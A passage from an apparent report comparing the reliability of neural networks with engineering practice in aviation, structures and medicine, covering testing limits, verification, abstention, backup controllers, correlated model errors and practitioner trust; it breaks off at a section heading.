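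Some failures are hard to recognise. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually with a simulation, which is itself a model and could be wrong.

### A billion hours

Regulators demand far more of airliners than of drivers. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) says the FAA wants each safety-critical system to average more than a billion flight-hours between failures. Human drivers have one death per 100 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is about one per 3.3 million hours, or 300 times as frequent as one failure per billion hours.

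| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy running nonstop | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Downer gives the test time for the last of these rates as 114,000 years, which is a billion hours. But a system that fails once per billion hours on average has a 37% chance of running that long without a failure. A test of that length with no failures would therefore support the claim with only 63% confidence.

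Fixing each bug as it is found and extrapolating the improvement would still take far too long to show that life-critical software is reliable enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, estimated the time using data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs from six programs one at a time. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, it would meet an aviation standard (a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight) after 23 repairs. However, the 23rd bug would show up about once in 100 trillion inputs, so finding it alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the six programs, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

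Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that anyone can claim only relatively modest reliability for software on scientific grounds. This holds whether programmers wrote the software or a training procedure produced it. But developers can sometimes prove what a conventional program will do, so they need not rely on testing alone.

### How airliners became reliable without the tests

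Modern airliners seem to achieve failure rates too low for any test to demonstrate. Officially, engineers test the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole. If two pumps each have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one flight in 100 million. But parts often fail together. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so an aircraft that hits one bird may lose more than one engine. If even 1% of a pump's failures also disable the other pump, both will fail about once in a million flights, or 100 times as often.

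The tests are open to dispute. To find out whether an engine can survive a bird strike, testers fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. Engineers have argued for years about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them.

Downer argues that regulators' predictions come true because they really depend on the record of earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change airliners so slowly that decades of flights by older models are good evidence about the next one. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers didn't adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades. When an airliner fails, investigators look for whatever the tests missed. Engineers then correct that fault and leave the rest of the design alone, so that earlier lessons still apply. They learned from the Comet crashes, for instance, not to put square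 corners on windows.

Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that engineers need experience because each improvement in reliability requires them to consider rarer events. To make a system fail once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000, they have to allow for conditions ten times as rare. Eventually these conditions become so obscure that nobody would think to test for them, and only service will reveal them. Some were discovered through fatal accidents, such as the one on Aloha Flight 243, which killed a flight attendant.

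Concorde lacked this history. The supersonic airliner had a new wing shape, new alloys and an unusually high cruising altitude. It flew for 24 years before its first fatal crash, near Paris in 2000, but the 14 aircraft that entered service made only about 50,000 flights in all. Even if all those flights had been safe, the rule of three could have excluded only a crash rate above one in 17,000. The Boeing 737 made about 232 million flights over the same period. At Concorde's rate of one crash per 50,000 flights, it would have crashed more than 4,600 times.

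A single crash can't establish Downer's conclusion that regulators were wrong about Concorde's safety. One crash in 50,000 flights is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in 2 million. A safer conclusion is that Concorde never flew enough for anyone to know whether the regulators were right.

### When the network changes every month

Developers of neural networks can collect experience much faster than Concorde's operators could, because they can run thousands of copies at once. But they change their products far more often than aircraft makers. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its data or its tools change. They want developers to record every such change, including changes to the model's instructions, and retest whatever it might affect.

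Suppose a fleet of robots runs for a million hours a month, and its developer installs a retrained network every month. If each network starts with a blank record, the developer can never rule out a failure rate below three per million hours. To rule out a rate of one failure per billion hours, the developer would have to keep the same network in place for 250 years.

Starting from a blank record after each update is too strict, because most updates presumably leave a lot unchanged. Salako and Muhammad mention statistical methods that count safe operation before a change as evidence of safety after it, assuming the change was an improvement. An aircraft engineer can often defend that assumption. If the only change is a thicker bracket, the engineer can use structural theory to work out which other parts it affects. A network's developer has much less basis for the assumption, because retraining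 can alter any of the weights. For example, fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also changed its advice about marriage.

The history of airliners therefore gives only limited support for relying on a network's record. Regulators could use the record of old aircraft to judge new ones only because engineers understood the aircraft well enough to tell which changes were small. Even then regulators had to use judgement because, as Downer notes, they could never define a "light modification" exactly. A record can replace a theory for a network that stays the same and does the same job, but after an update a developer cannot tell from the record how much of it still applies.

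Some records stay good when conditions change. Waymo reports that its taxis remained about as safe while it extended its service to airports and other more complex environments. This is encouraging evidence about injury crashes, which are common enough to count, but it is little help with failures too rare for even the old record to reveal.

AI systems that update themselves make the problem harder, because the system in use may no longer be the one people tested. Pan and colleagues would treat each self-update as a repair, with a version number, independent tests, and human approval for any change with serious consequences. Developers could then at least tell which version a record belongs to, if updates were infrequent enough to test.

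### Predicting without explaining

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* offers a different reply to the sceptic. Instead of asking how a network works or trying to prove that it is always right, developers can look for the conditions in which they can predict that it will succeed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls these conditions the validity envelope. It is the largest set of cases that meets two requirements:

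average success ≥ ω

average of (c − y)² ≤ σ

Here c is the predicted chance of success, y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the user chooses the limits ω and σ. Suppose a hospital wants a network to read 10,000 scans. A predictor correctly gives it a 99% chance of success on each of 8,000 scans and a 60% chance on each of the other 2,000. The average squared error of these predictions is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, for the first group and 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, for the second. If the hospital sets ω at 0.99 and σ at 0.01, the envelope contains exactly the 8,000 scans in the first group. The network can read those, and doctors can read the rest.

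Nobody in this example has to know how the network reads a scan, but the hospital still needs evidence that the predictor is right, and that evidence is another record. If the network makes no errors, the hospital needs 3,000 scans inside the envelope to show that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of them. Future scans must also resemble those 3,000, and existing predictors become less accurate on unfamiliar material. This approach therefore still has the limits of a record, but it lets people use a network where its record is good and avoid using it elsewhere.

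### What medicine accepts

Doctors often use a treatment because there is evidence that it helps, even when nobody can explain how it works. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and psychiatrists have long used lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism remains uncertain.

Doctors have sometimes harmed patients by acting on mistaken explanations. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because they believed this would make the disease less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, expecting the supplements to protect them. They stopped the trial early because these participants had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group. About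 half of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail there, although they usually had a plausible theory behind them.

A network that diagnoses disease more accurately than doctors could save lives even if nobody understands it, and choosing a simpler but less accurate network instead could lead to deaths. Sceptics ask too much when they demand a theory here, because medicine has no theory as good as a bridge designer's. Doctors therefore often have to choose between two methods that nobody fully understands.

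But medicine accepts unexplained treatments only under certain conditions. A drug goes through trials against the existing treatment, and regulators approve it for particular uses. Its molecule stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may replace a network within months. Trials can still miss rare side effects. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000, or 1,000 cases among a million users. Doctors accept this uncertainty because the patients are already ill and the harm usually affects one patient at a time. These would be poor reasons to accept the same uncertainty about a network that controls a power grid.

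Restricting a network to the task it was tested on also requires people to know what that task was. Researchers found that a network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction was correct for patients receiving the usual care, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could go home might have sent away some of the patients most in need of treatment. Testing the network's accuracy on past patients could not have revealed this, because its predictions for them were right. The researchers noticed the problem by studying simpler models whose workings they could read, and chose to use one of those instead.

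*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against unexplainable systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. This distinction makes sense if a doctor can check the network's answer against other evidence, but it matters much less if the doctor has no such evidence and simply follows the network.

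### Learning how a network works

A system with an enormous number of parts may still follow simple rules at a larger scale. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody could list their positions, but engineers can predict its pressure from its temperature and density. Worden says that a tractable theory of a large network is literally impossible because any such theory would depend on billions of weights, but the number of weights does not by itself rule one out. Researchers have to study networks to find out whether they follow simple rules too.

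Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a network, had found some such regularities by late 2026. For example, strengthening GPT-4o's "toxic persona" feature makes the model give malicious answers. This regularity is a small piece of theory in Worden's sense, because it predicts what the model will do after a change nobody had made before.

Finding one feature that affects misalignment is still a long way from a theory of the whole model. Other features also affect misalignment, so suppressing this one would not rule out bad behaviour caused by the others. A safety case needs to show that certain things will not happen, and a list of known causes cannot do this unless it is complete. Researchers can also misread what they find, as with the deception probes that seem to respond to villains and role play.

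A partial explanation can still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations which only approximate a network's reasoning can improve doctors' understanding of it and the combined accuracy of doctors and networks. That is a good reason to give these explanations to a doctor who is checking a diagnosis, but it does not justify removing the doctor, because the approximation may fail in the same unusual case where the network fails.

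### Proving what a network cannot do

Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee, a mathematical proof that a network will behave in a certain way for every input in a stated range. For example, in the simple classifier that tells lions from libraries, changing every brightness value in a picture by up to one step can lower its score by at most 5.9. If a picture scores 7 for "lion", no such change can make the classifier label it a library. This one calculation covers every possible altered picture, which testing could not do. Each of the picture's 150,528 values can go up, go down or stay the same, so there are 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ versions, a number with about 72,000 digits.

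Proofs are harder for real networks because most of their units do more than add their inputs. A common type of unit passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each unit can therefore be on or off, and 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification programs calculate the range of values each unit could take and use those ranges to calculate the next layer's, which avoids checking every combination.

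This saves time but can lose information. Suppose two units always have the same value, between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. A program that tracks only the two ranges will calculate that the result could be anything from −1 to 1, and may fail to prove a true statement about the network. It can divide the inputs into smaller ranges and try again, but the number of ranges can grow very quickly.

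In 2017 researchers at Stanford used a more exact method on a set of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 such units and took only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The researchers could prove, for example, that within stated limits a network would not indicate that the way was clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Later programs have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually prove only that small changes to a particular picture will not change its label.

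These results contradict Worden's claim that nobody can prove a general property of a network. They also show why such proofs are hard to extend to language models, which are larger and whose failures are harder to define. An engineer can describe a collision course with five numbers, but nobody has an equally exact description of bad medical advice or a misleading summary. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes full verification as no longer feasible for many AI systems, especially general-purpose ones, and accepts estimates of where they succeed instead.

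A proof also covers only the conditions written into it. The collision-avoidance proof assumes that the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly. If they don't, the network may behave exactly as proved and still steer the aircraft into danger.

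## Designing for failures that give warning and stay small

A structural calculation, like a proof about a neural network, covers only the conditions written into it. Engineers therefore add spare strength, choose members that bend visibly before they break, divide structures so that a collapse stops partway, and give each load more than one path to the ground. Developers can do something similar with neural networks, but most of these methods work less well there.

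### Spare strength

A safety factor of 1.5 does not tell an engineer how likely a failure is, because that also depends on how much the load and the strength vary. The reliability index, β, takes this into account. If load and strength are independent and both follow bell curves,

β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

where μR and σR are the mean and standard deviation of the strength, and μS and σS are those of the load. The top line is the average margin and the bottom line is the margin's standard deviation, so β is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. In JCSS's *Reliability*, part of a model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, the index corresponds to a failure probability of Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

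Suppose a beam's mean load is 100 and the standard deviations of its load and strength are both 15. A mean strength of 150 gives a β of about 2.4 and a failure probability of about 1%. A mean strength of 200 gives a β of about 4.7 and a failure probability of about one in a million. Making the beam a third stronger therefore reduces the calculated risk by a factor of more than 7,000.

The extra strength also protects against some surprises. If tenants install unexpected heavy machinery and the mean load rises to 140, the weaker beam has a 32% chance of failing, but the stronger one only about 0.2%. But suppose the structure can also fail by twisting in the wind, with a true probability of one in 1,000, and the model leaves this out. The real risk for the stronger design is then about one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, and more bending strength won't lower it.

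Thoft-Christensen (2008), in *System Reliability*, warns that these probabilities describe an idealised model, not the structure itself. Most structural failures result from serious human mistakes in design, construction, maintenance or use. The calculation excludes such mistakes, so its results are much lower than observed failure rates. Lecture notes from Gdańsk University of Technology give calculated probabilities for buildings and bridges of between one in a million and one in 100 million, but an actual yearly rate for American bridges of between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. The index is more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting how many structures will fail.

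In a classifier, the nearest thing to a safety margin is the distance between a picture's score and the point at which the label would change. But that margin applies to only one picture and one type of alteration. A beam's bending strength helps against snow, furniture and crowds because they all put weight on the beam. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for everything that might cause a network to make mistakes. The Go program KataGo had a huge margin over human players in overall strength, but it lost to an adversary that amateurs could beat.

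### Beams that sag before they break

Two beams with the same β can fail in very different ways. Concrete resists squeezing well but is only about a tenth as strong in tension, according to lecture slides from the University of Michigan. When a beam sags, its underside stretches, so builders put steel bars there.

If a reinforced concrete beam contains a moderate amount of steel, an overload makes the bars yield, meaning they stretch permanently but still carry their load. The beam sags and wide cracks open underneath, so people have time to prop it up or get out. Engineers call this a ductile failure. If the beam contains too much steel, the concrete along the top crushes before the bars yield, and the beam gives way suddenly, in a brittle failure. Adding steel can therefore make a beam stronger but also make it fail without warning. Too little steel also makes a beam brittle, because the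 bars cannot take over the tension when the concrete cracks.

The American concrete code deals with this by setting a minimum for how far the steel must have stretched by the time the concrete crushes. Designers assume that concrete crushes at a strain of 0.003, when it has shortened by 0.3%. Common reinforcing steel yields at a strain of about 0.002, and the Michigan slides give 0.005 as the strain it should reach. The effect on the amount of steel follows from geometry. A beam's cross-section stays almost flat as it bends, so the strain changes evenly from the top of the beam to the bars:

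steel strain = 0.003 × (d − c) / c

Here d is the depth of the bars below the top of the beam, and c is the depth of the part in compression. The pull in the steel must balance the push in the concrete, which is roughly proportional to c. More steel therefore means a larger c and less strain in the bars. If c were 0.6d, the steel would yield just as the concrete crushed. For the bars to reach a strain of 0.005, c can be at most 0.375d, so the beam may contain only about five-eighths of the steel that would make yielding and crushing coincide.

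Hardisty (2019), in *Service and Limit State Performance of RC Beams with High-Strength Reinforcement*, loaded eight beams until they failed. Among the four with a lot of steel, beams whose bars had stretched less when the concrete crushed could deform less before failing. For the same stretch, beams with high-strength steel deformed at least as much as beams with ordinary steel. In the four with little steel, bars that broke at a stress not far above their yield point stretched mostly within a short length, so the beam could bend less before failing. Some high-strength steels break this close to their yield point, so an engineer who substitutes a stronger steel needs to check again that the beam will bend enough to give warning.

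### Networks that decline to answer

A network can warn of a likely mistake by abstaining, which means declining to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. A person or another system then handles the case. A higher threshold should prevent more mistakes, but it also leaves more cases for that person or system to handle.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real networks with an ideal one that accepts all its right answers before any of its wrong ones. If a network would be right on a share a of all cases, and it answers a share c of them, the best possible accuracy on those it answers is

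1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

A network that is right 90% of the time could ideally answer 90% of cases without a mistake and decline the rest. If it answered 95% of cases, its accuracy on them could be at most 94.7%. Real networks fall short of these limits, partly because some cases are ambiguous and partly because the networks are sometimes more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. Rabanser and Papernot found that the usual corrections for overconfidence do little to fix this, because they seldom change how a network ranks cases by confidence.

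Distribution shift can harm abstention more than it harms overall accuracy. Suppose a network would misread 100 of 1,000 scans, and it leaves 200 for doctors to check, including 80 it would misread. The 800 it answers then contain 20 mistakes, or 2.5%. At another hospital with different scanners, it would misread 200 of 1,000. If it is as confident as before, it might again leave 200 for doctors, including 80 it would misread. The 800 it answers would then contain 120 mistakes, or 15%. The network would misread twice as many scans overall, but the answers nobody checks would contain six times as many mistakes.

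Published tests show the same pattern. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested abstention on pictures with five levels of artificial damage and on cancer images from a hospital system absent from the training data. As the shift grew, accuracy on the accepted cases fell further below the ideal, and the networks were often confidently wrong. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave a Gemini model only a third as many frames from each video. The model's confidence changed only modestly, even though it had much less evidence.

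Developers can use better signals than a network's ordinary confidence to decide when it should abstain. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) reports that methods based on likelihood ratios, which compare how probable a case is among the network's right answers and among its wrong ones, outperformed earlier methods on images and text that differed from the training data. A hospital with new scanners would need to know whether these methods work as well on such data as on familiar data, which this result doesn't show.

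A concrete beam and a neural network differ in where their warnings come from. A ductile beam will sag under any overload that acts by bending it, even one that nobody imagined, because the load itself causes the sagging. A network's confidence comes from the same training as its answers and can be wrong for the same reason. For example, KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning stayed high until shortly before it lost.

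### Stopping a collapse partway

In 1968 a gas explosion blew out a wall panel on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a London tower block, and an entire corner of the building collapsed. Too little steel connected the panels, so the load had no other route to the ground. Building codes now generally call for strong connections, so that if a column fails, its neighbours can carry its load.

Makoond, Setiawan and colleagues (2024), in *Arresting failure propagation in buildings through collapse isolation*, show that strong connections can be harmful when the initial damage is large. If part of the building is certain to collapse, strong connections let the falling floors drag down columns elsewhere that would otherwise have stood. They propose making the connections between beams and columns strong enough to carry loads across a small gap, but weaker than the columns. In a large collapse the connections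 break first, as a fuse blows before the wiring overheats, and the falling part separates from the rest.

Materials vary, so this order of failure needs a margin too. If the connections have a mean strength of 150, the columns can resist a mean pull of 200, and both standard deviations are 15, the reliability index is again about 2.4. A given connection has about a 1% chance of being stronger than its column. The designer can't reduce this risk just by weakening the connections, because they would no longer hold after a small failure.

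The researchers tested the design on a full-size, two-storey building of precast concrete, 15 metres by 12. They loaded the part they expected to fall with nearly twice the weight that European standards specify for accidents. First they slowly removed two columns on either side of a corner column, and the building stood with little permanent damage. Then they suddenly removed the corner column. That part of the building fell and pulled the rest sideways, about as far as seismic designers allow for an earthquake expected once in 2,500 years. Steel bars in the connections snapped before any column failed, and the rest of the building stayed up, damaged but intact enough for people to have escaped.

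The researchers also concluded from a simulation that a conventional design would have collapsed completely. They did not build one, but the same simulation method accurately predicted how the real building would behave, which is good evidence, though it comes from a different design.

The method has since worked in a second full-scale test. ICITECH's *ENDURE project achieves major milestone with full-scale partial collapse test* (2026), an announcement from the researchers' institute in Valencia, describes how nearly half of a steel building survived the sudden loss of three columns. CORDIS's *Fuse-based segmentation design*, a project report published by the European Commission, says that the team studied 40 real collapses and planned to test a building made of concrete cast on site. According to CORDIS, builders may be slow to adopt the method because it is complex, and a follow-up project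 aims to simplify it. The method also needs sound structure beyond the break, which was missing in the Aloha Airlines aircraft whose panels failed to contain a tear.

### Limits and backup controllers

Developers can contain a network's failures by limiting what it can do. An airline could let an AI customer service agent refund at most $200 at a time and $5,000 a day. If ordinary software outside the agent enforces these limits, the agent cannot pay out more than $5,000 a day in bad refunds. The limits are the closest counterpart to the breakable connections in the Valencia building because they work even if the airline did not foresee the fault.

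Copies of a network also need a limit on their combined losses. A hidden flaw in one building seldom brings down others at the same time, but 1,000 copies of an agent share every flaw and may all meet the same trigger. If each copy has only its own limit of $5,000, together they could lose $5 million in a day.

A restricted operating range limits the conditions in which a network is used, rather than what it does. An operator might allow a self-driving car only on certain roads, below a certain speed and in clear weather. The restriction is most dependable when something other than the network, such as a map, a speedometer or a visibility sensor, can check whether the conditions hold. Unusual road layouts are harder to exclude because the operator may have no instrument that detects them.

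A backup controller takes over when the network is about to do something dangerous. It can be far simpler than the network because it only has to keep the system safe, not do the whole job well. For a car, it might brake whenever the clear distance ahead falls below

vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 20 metres a second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres for the delay and 40 to stop. The network can drive as it likes while the road ahead is clear for more than 50 metres. Engineers can check this rule, and the switch that hands over control, without understanding the network. This is the arrangement that Worden would accept for critical tasks.

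The rule handles only the danger it was written for. It will not keep the car from drifting into a cyclist beside it, and it might stop the car on a level crossing. It also needs a correct distance, so the backup needs its own sensor, such as radar. If it relies on the same camera and image network that failed to detect a lorry, it will not brake for the lorry either.

A backup also needs something safe to do. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup must be a controller that can fly and land it. A language model that gives medical advice can easily decline to answer, but deciding when it should is difficult because no simple formula separates good advice from bad the way stopping distance separates safe driving from unsafe.

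### Sharing a load

Structures often survive the loss of a part because other parts can carry its load, but survival depends partly on how the part fails. Thoft-Christensen describes a method of analysis in which a failed ductile member still carries load at its full capacity, while a failed brittle member carries none.

Suppose two bars share a load of 150, so that each should carry 75. One can bear 100, but the other has a flaw and can bear only 70. If the flawed bar is ductile, it yields and keeps carrying 70, the sound bar carries the other 80, and the structure stands. If the flawed bar is brittle, it snaps, and the sound bar must carry all 150 and breaks too. The structure has a spare path for the load in both cases, but the path helps only if the flawed bar fails gradually.

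Two networks that do the same job don't share a load in this way. Each has to solve the whole problem, and a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If both fail with probability p, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the probability that they fail together is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two networks each fail on 1% of cases and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of cases. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on about 0.5% of cases, or 50 times as often. Even a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the rate of joint failure, so engineers who rely on two networks need evidence that their failures are unrelated.

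### How often models make the same mistake

When two networks fail together, they do the most harm if they give the same wrong answer, because comparing their outputs then does not reveal the error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

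Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a good examiner writes wrong answers that look right, and people fall for the same ones too. But models from the same company agreed more often, which the questions alone cannot explain. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and its preliminary analysis suggests that harder questions are not the main cause. A developer who replaces two models with more accurate ones will see fewer failures, but the new models may make the same mistake in a larger share of those that remain.

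Two papers from 2026 measured correlations directly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. When n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

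n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The three models are therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is only rough, and all three models are now old.

In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judged whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.52, so the five were worth about 1.6 independent judges. This result is harder to interpret because the correlation is between answers rather than errors, and models also agree when they are all correct.

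### What voting can and cannot do

Programmers have long tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking the majority output, a method called N-version programming. Coding models have made the extra versions cheap to produce. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) collected programs from 12 models for 224 problems in five programming languages. Voting improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently, and no combination of models did better than the best single model. Combining different models helped more than using different programming languages, and rewording the instructions made almost no difference.

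*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that correlated failures rule out the ideal gain from voting but do not make extra versions useless. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three versions written by AI agents cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. This does not contradict the study of 12 models, because an average version is easier to beat than the best one. Voting is most useful when it is unclear which of several versions is best.

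Someone who knows which model is best may do better using it alone than taking a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5%. If 15 models were each right on 75% of questions and failed independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. The Colombian result was much worse because models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

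The same results suggest that comparing answers from several models is more useful for detecting possible errors than for choosing an answer by majority vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so they could all have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. A law firm could accept unanimous answers and send the remaining questions to a lawyer. But one weak model is enough to break unanimity, so the lawyer might end up with most of the questions. The firm would do better with a few strong models that tend to make different mistakes.

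Even a large group of language models can all fail on the same problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A statistical estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together was only 2.6%, so a developer who tests models two at a time may underestimate how often all of them will fail together.

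*Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that buying models from different companies is only weak evidence that they will fail independently, because the companies train on overlapping text and test on many of the same questions. A check that works differently, such as a radar beside a camera or a calculator beside a language model, shares fewer causes of failure with the network. But models that write or check a program usually work from the same specification, so if it leaves out the wind, every version of the program may leave it out too.

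## Why practitioners hold back from systems they cannot predict

Limits, backups and second opinions make a neural network safer to use, but someone still has to decide whether to act on its output. Engineers, doctors and programmers often refuse to, or do so only if they can check everything first. Their caution is sometimes justified, but it can also lead to worse results.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

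Trust is an attitude, which Doyle and colleagues define as a person's positive expectation of how an AI system will perform when nobody supervises it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output without checking it. A system is trustworthy if it performs well enough to deserve that reliance.

A person can trust a system without relying on it. A structural engineer may fully trust a program and still check its results by hand because the firm requires it. People can also rely on a system they do not trust, as when a pilot in thick cloud doubts the altimeter but has no other way to judge the aircraft's height. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) point out in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* that developers cannot build trust into a product, because trust is a feeling in the user. Developers can make the product predictable, which encourages trust.

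*Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, similarly describes trust as forming when people can anticipate what a system will do. People can misuse a system if they trust it too much, or leave a good one unused if they trust it too little. The review reports that distrust has slowed the adoption of AI in manufacturing and medical imaging. Regulation and legal worries have also slowed adoption in imaging, so low use does not prove distrust.

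### Reasons for hesitating

An unpredictable system can cause losses that its user cannot limit in advance. If a structural program is always within 2% of the right answer, an engineer can cover the error by adding 2% to the safety margin. If the program is usually exact but can occasionally be wrong by any amount, no margin is large enough, even if its average error is smaller.

Checking is also hard to plan. Suppose a network examines 10,000 photographs of welds and misjudges 100. If all its mistakes are among the 500 photographs taken in poor light, an inspector can find them all by rechecking those 500. If the mistakes could be anywhere, rechecking 500 photographs at random will find about five. To find all 100, the inspector has to recheck every photograph, so the network saves little work. Planning is harder still with AI agents, because they are inconsistent and may fail today at a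 task they completed yesterday.

People who rely on a system's output may also have to answer for it. A licensed engineer who signs a design is responsible for it, even if software produced the numbers, and would struggle to defend a result that nobody can explain. Kapusta and colleagues expect military operators and commanders to hesitate for a similar reason. Developers may see this differently. Those interviewed by Vakkuri and colleagues tried to prevent harm, but they held users ultimately responsible for how they used the output and thought users had little need to know how the system worked inside.

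One unexplained mistake also makes practitioners wonder what else may be wrong. Sceptics such as Worden attribute this worry to the lack of a theory of trained networks, but a single odd result can cause it, as happened in the 1990s project on predicting deaths from pneumonia.

### The network that researchers left unused

The project compared several ways of deciding which pneumonia patients a hospital should admit and which it could treat at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the results. On one set of patients, the best neural network had an AUROC of 0.86 for ranking those who died above those who survived. Logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weighted score for each fact about the patient, had an AUROC of 0.77. On a second set, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

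The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression. They had also trained a program that produced readable rules, including one that said asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Intensive care explained most of this pattern, but Caruana (2017) adds in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble earlier and get help sooner.

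An example with invented figures shows how this could mislead a hospital. Suppose pneumonia kills 15% of asthma patients who stay at home, 5% of those who go straight to intensive care, and 11% of patients without asthma. If nearly all the asthma patients in the records went to intensive care, a program trained on those records will estimate their risk of death at about 5%, lower than for patients without asthma. A hospital that used this estimate to decide whom to send home would raise the risk to 15% for the asthma patients it sent home.

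The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern too, because it was trained on the same data, but nobody had seen the pattern in the network itself. They knew several ways to correct that one error, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they set the network aside because they could not tell what other errors it contained. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive care, the network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern as well, but there the researchers could correct it by changing the weight on asthma.

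Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on the second set, which contained 14,199 patients. The model has a graph for each fact about a patient, showing how that fact changes the predicted risk, and doctors can inspect or redraw it. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. Caruana later reported the same for heart disease. He believes the old network had also learned at least some of these additional patterns, which the rule-based program had not revealed.

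Whether such a pattern is an error depends on what the model is used for. An insurer forecasting how many patients will survive under normal care should keep the asthma pattern, because it makes the prediction more accurate.

In choosing logistic regression, the researchers accepted a model that was clearly worse at ranking risk on the first set of patients, and sending the wrong patients home can kill people whatever the reason for the mistake. They could also have tested the network by changing one fact about a patient at a time and watching the predicted risk. With 46 facts per patient, this would have been manageable and might well have exposed the chest-pain pattern. Testing combinations would have been much harder, because there are 1,035 pairs of facts and 15,180 sets of three, and doctors would have had to decide which of the effects made medical sense. Since the researchers had a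 readable alternative and were planning to try the method on real patients, their decision was reasonable. The later model largely removed the need to choose between accuracy and readability for a table of 46 facts, but a language model has no comparably short list of inputs to graph.

### What practitioners report

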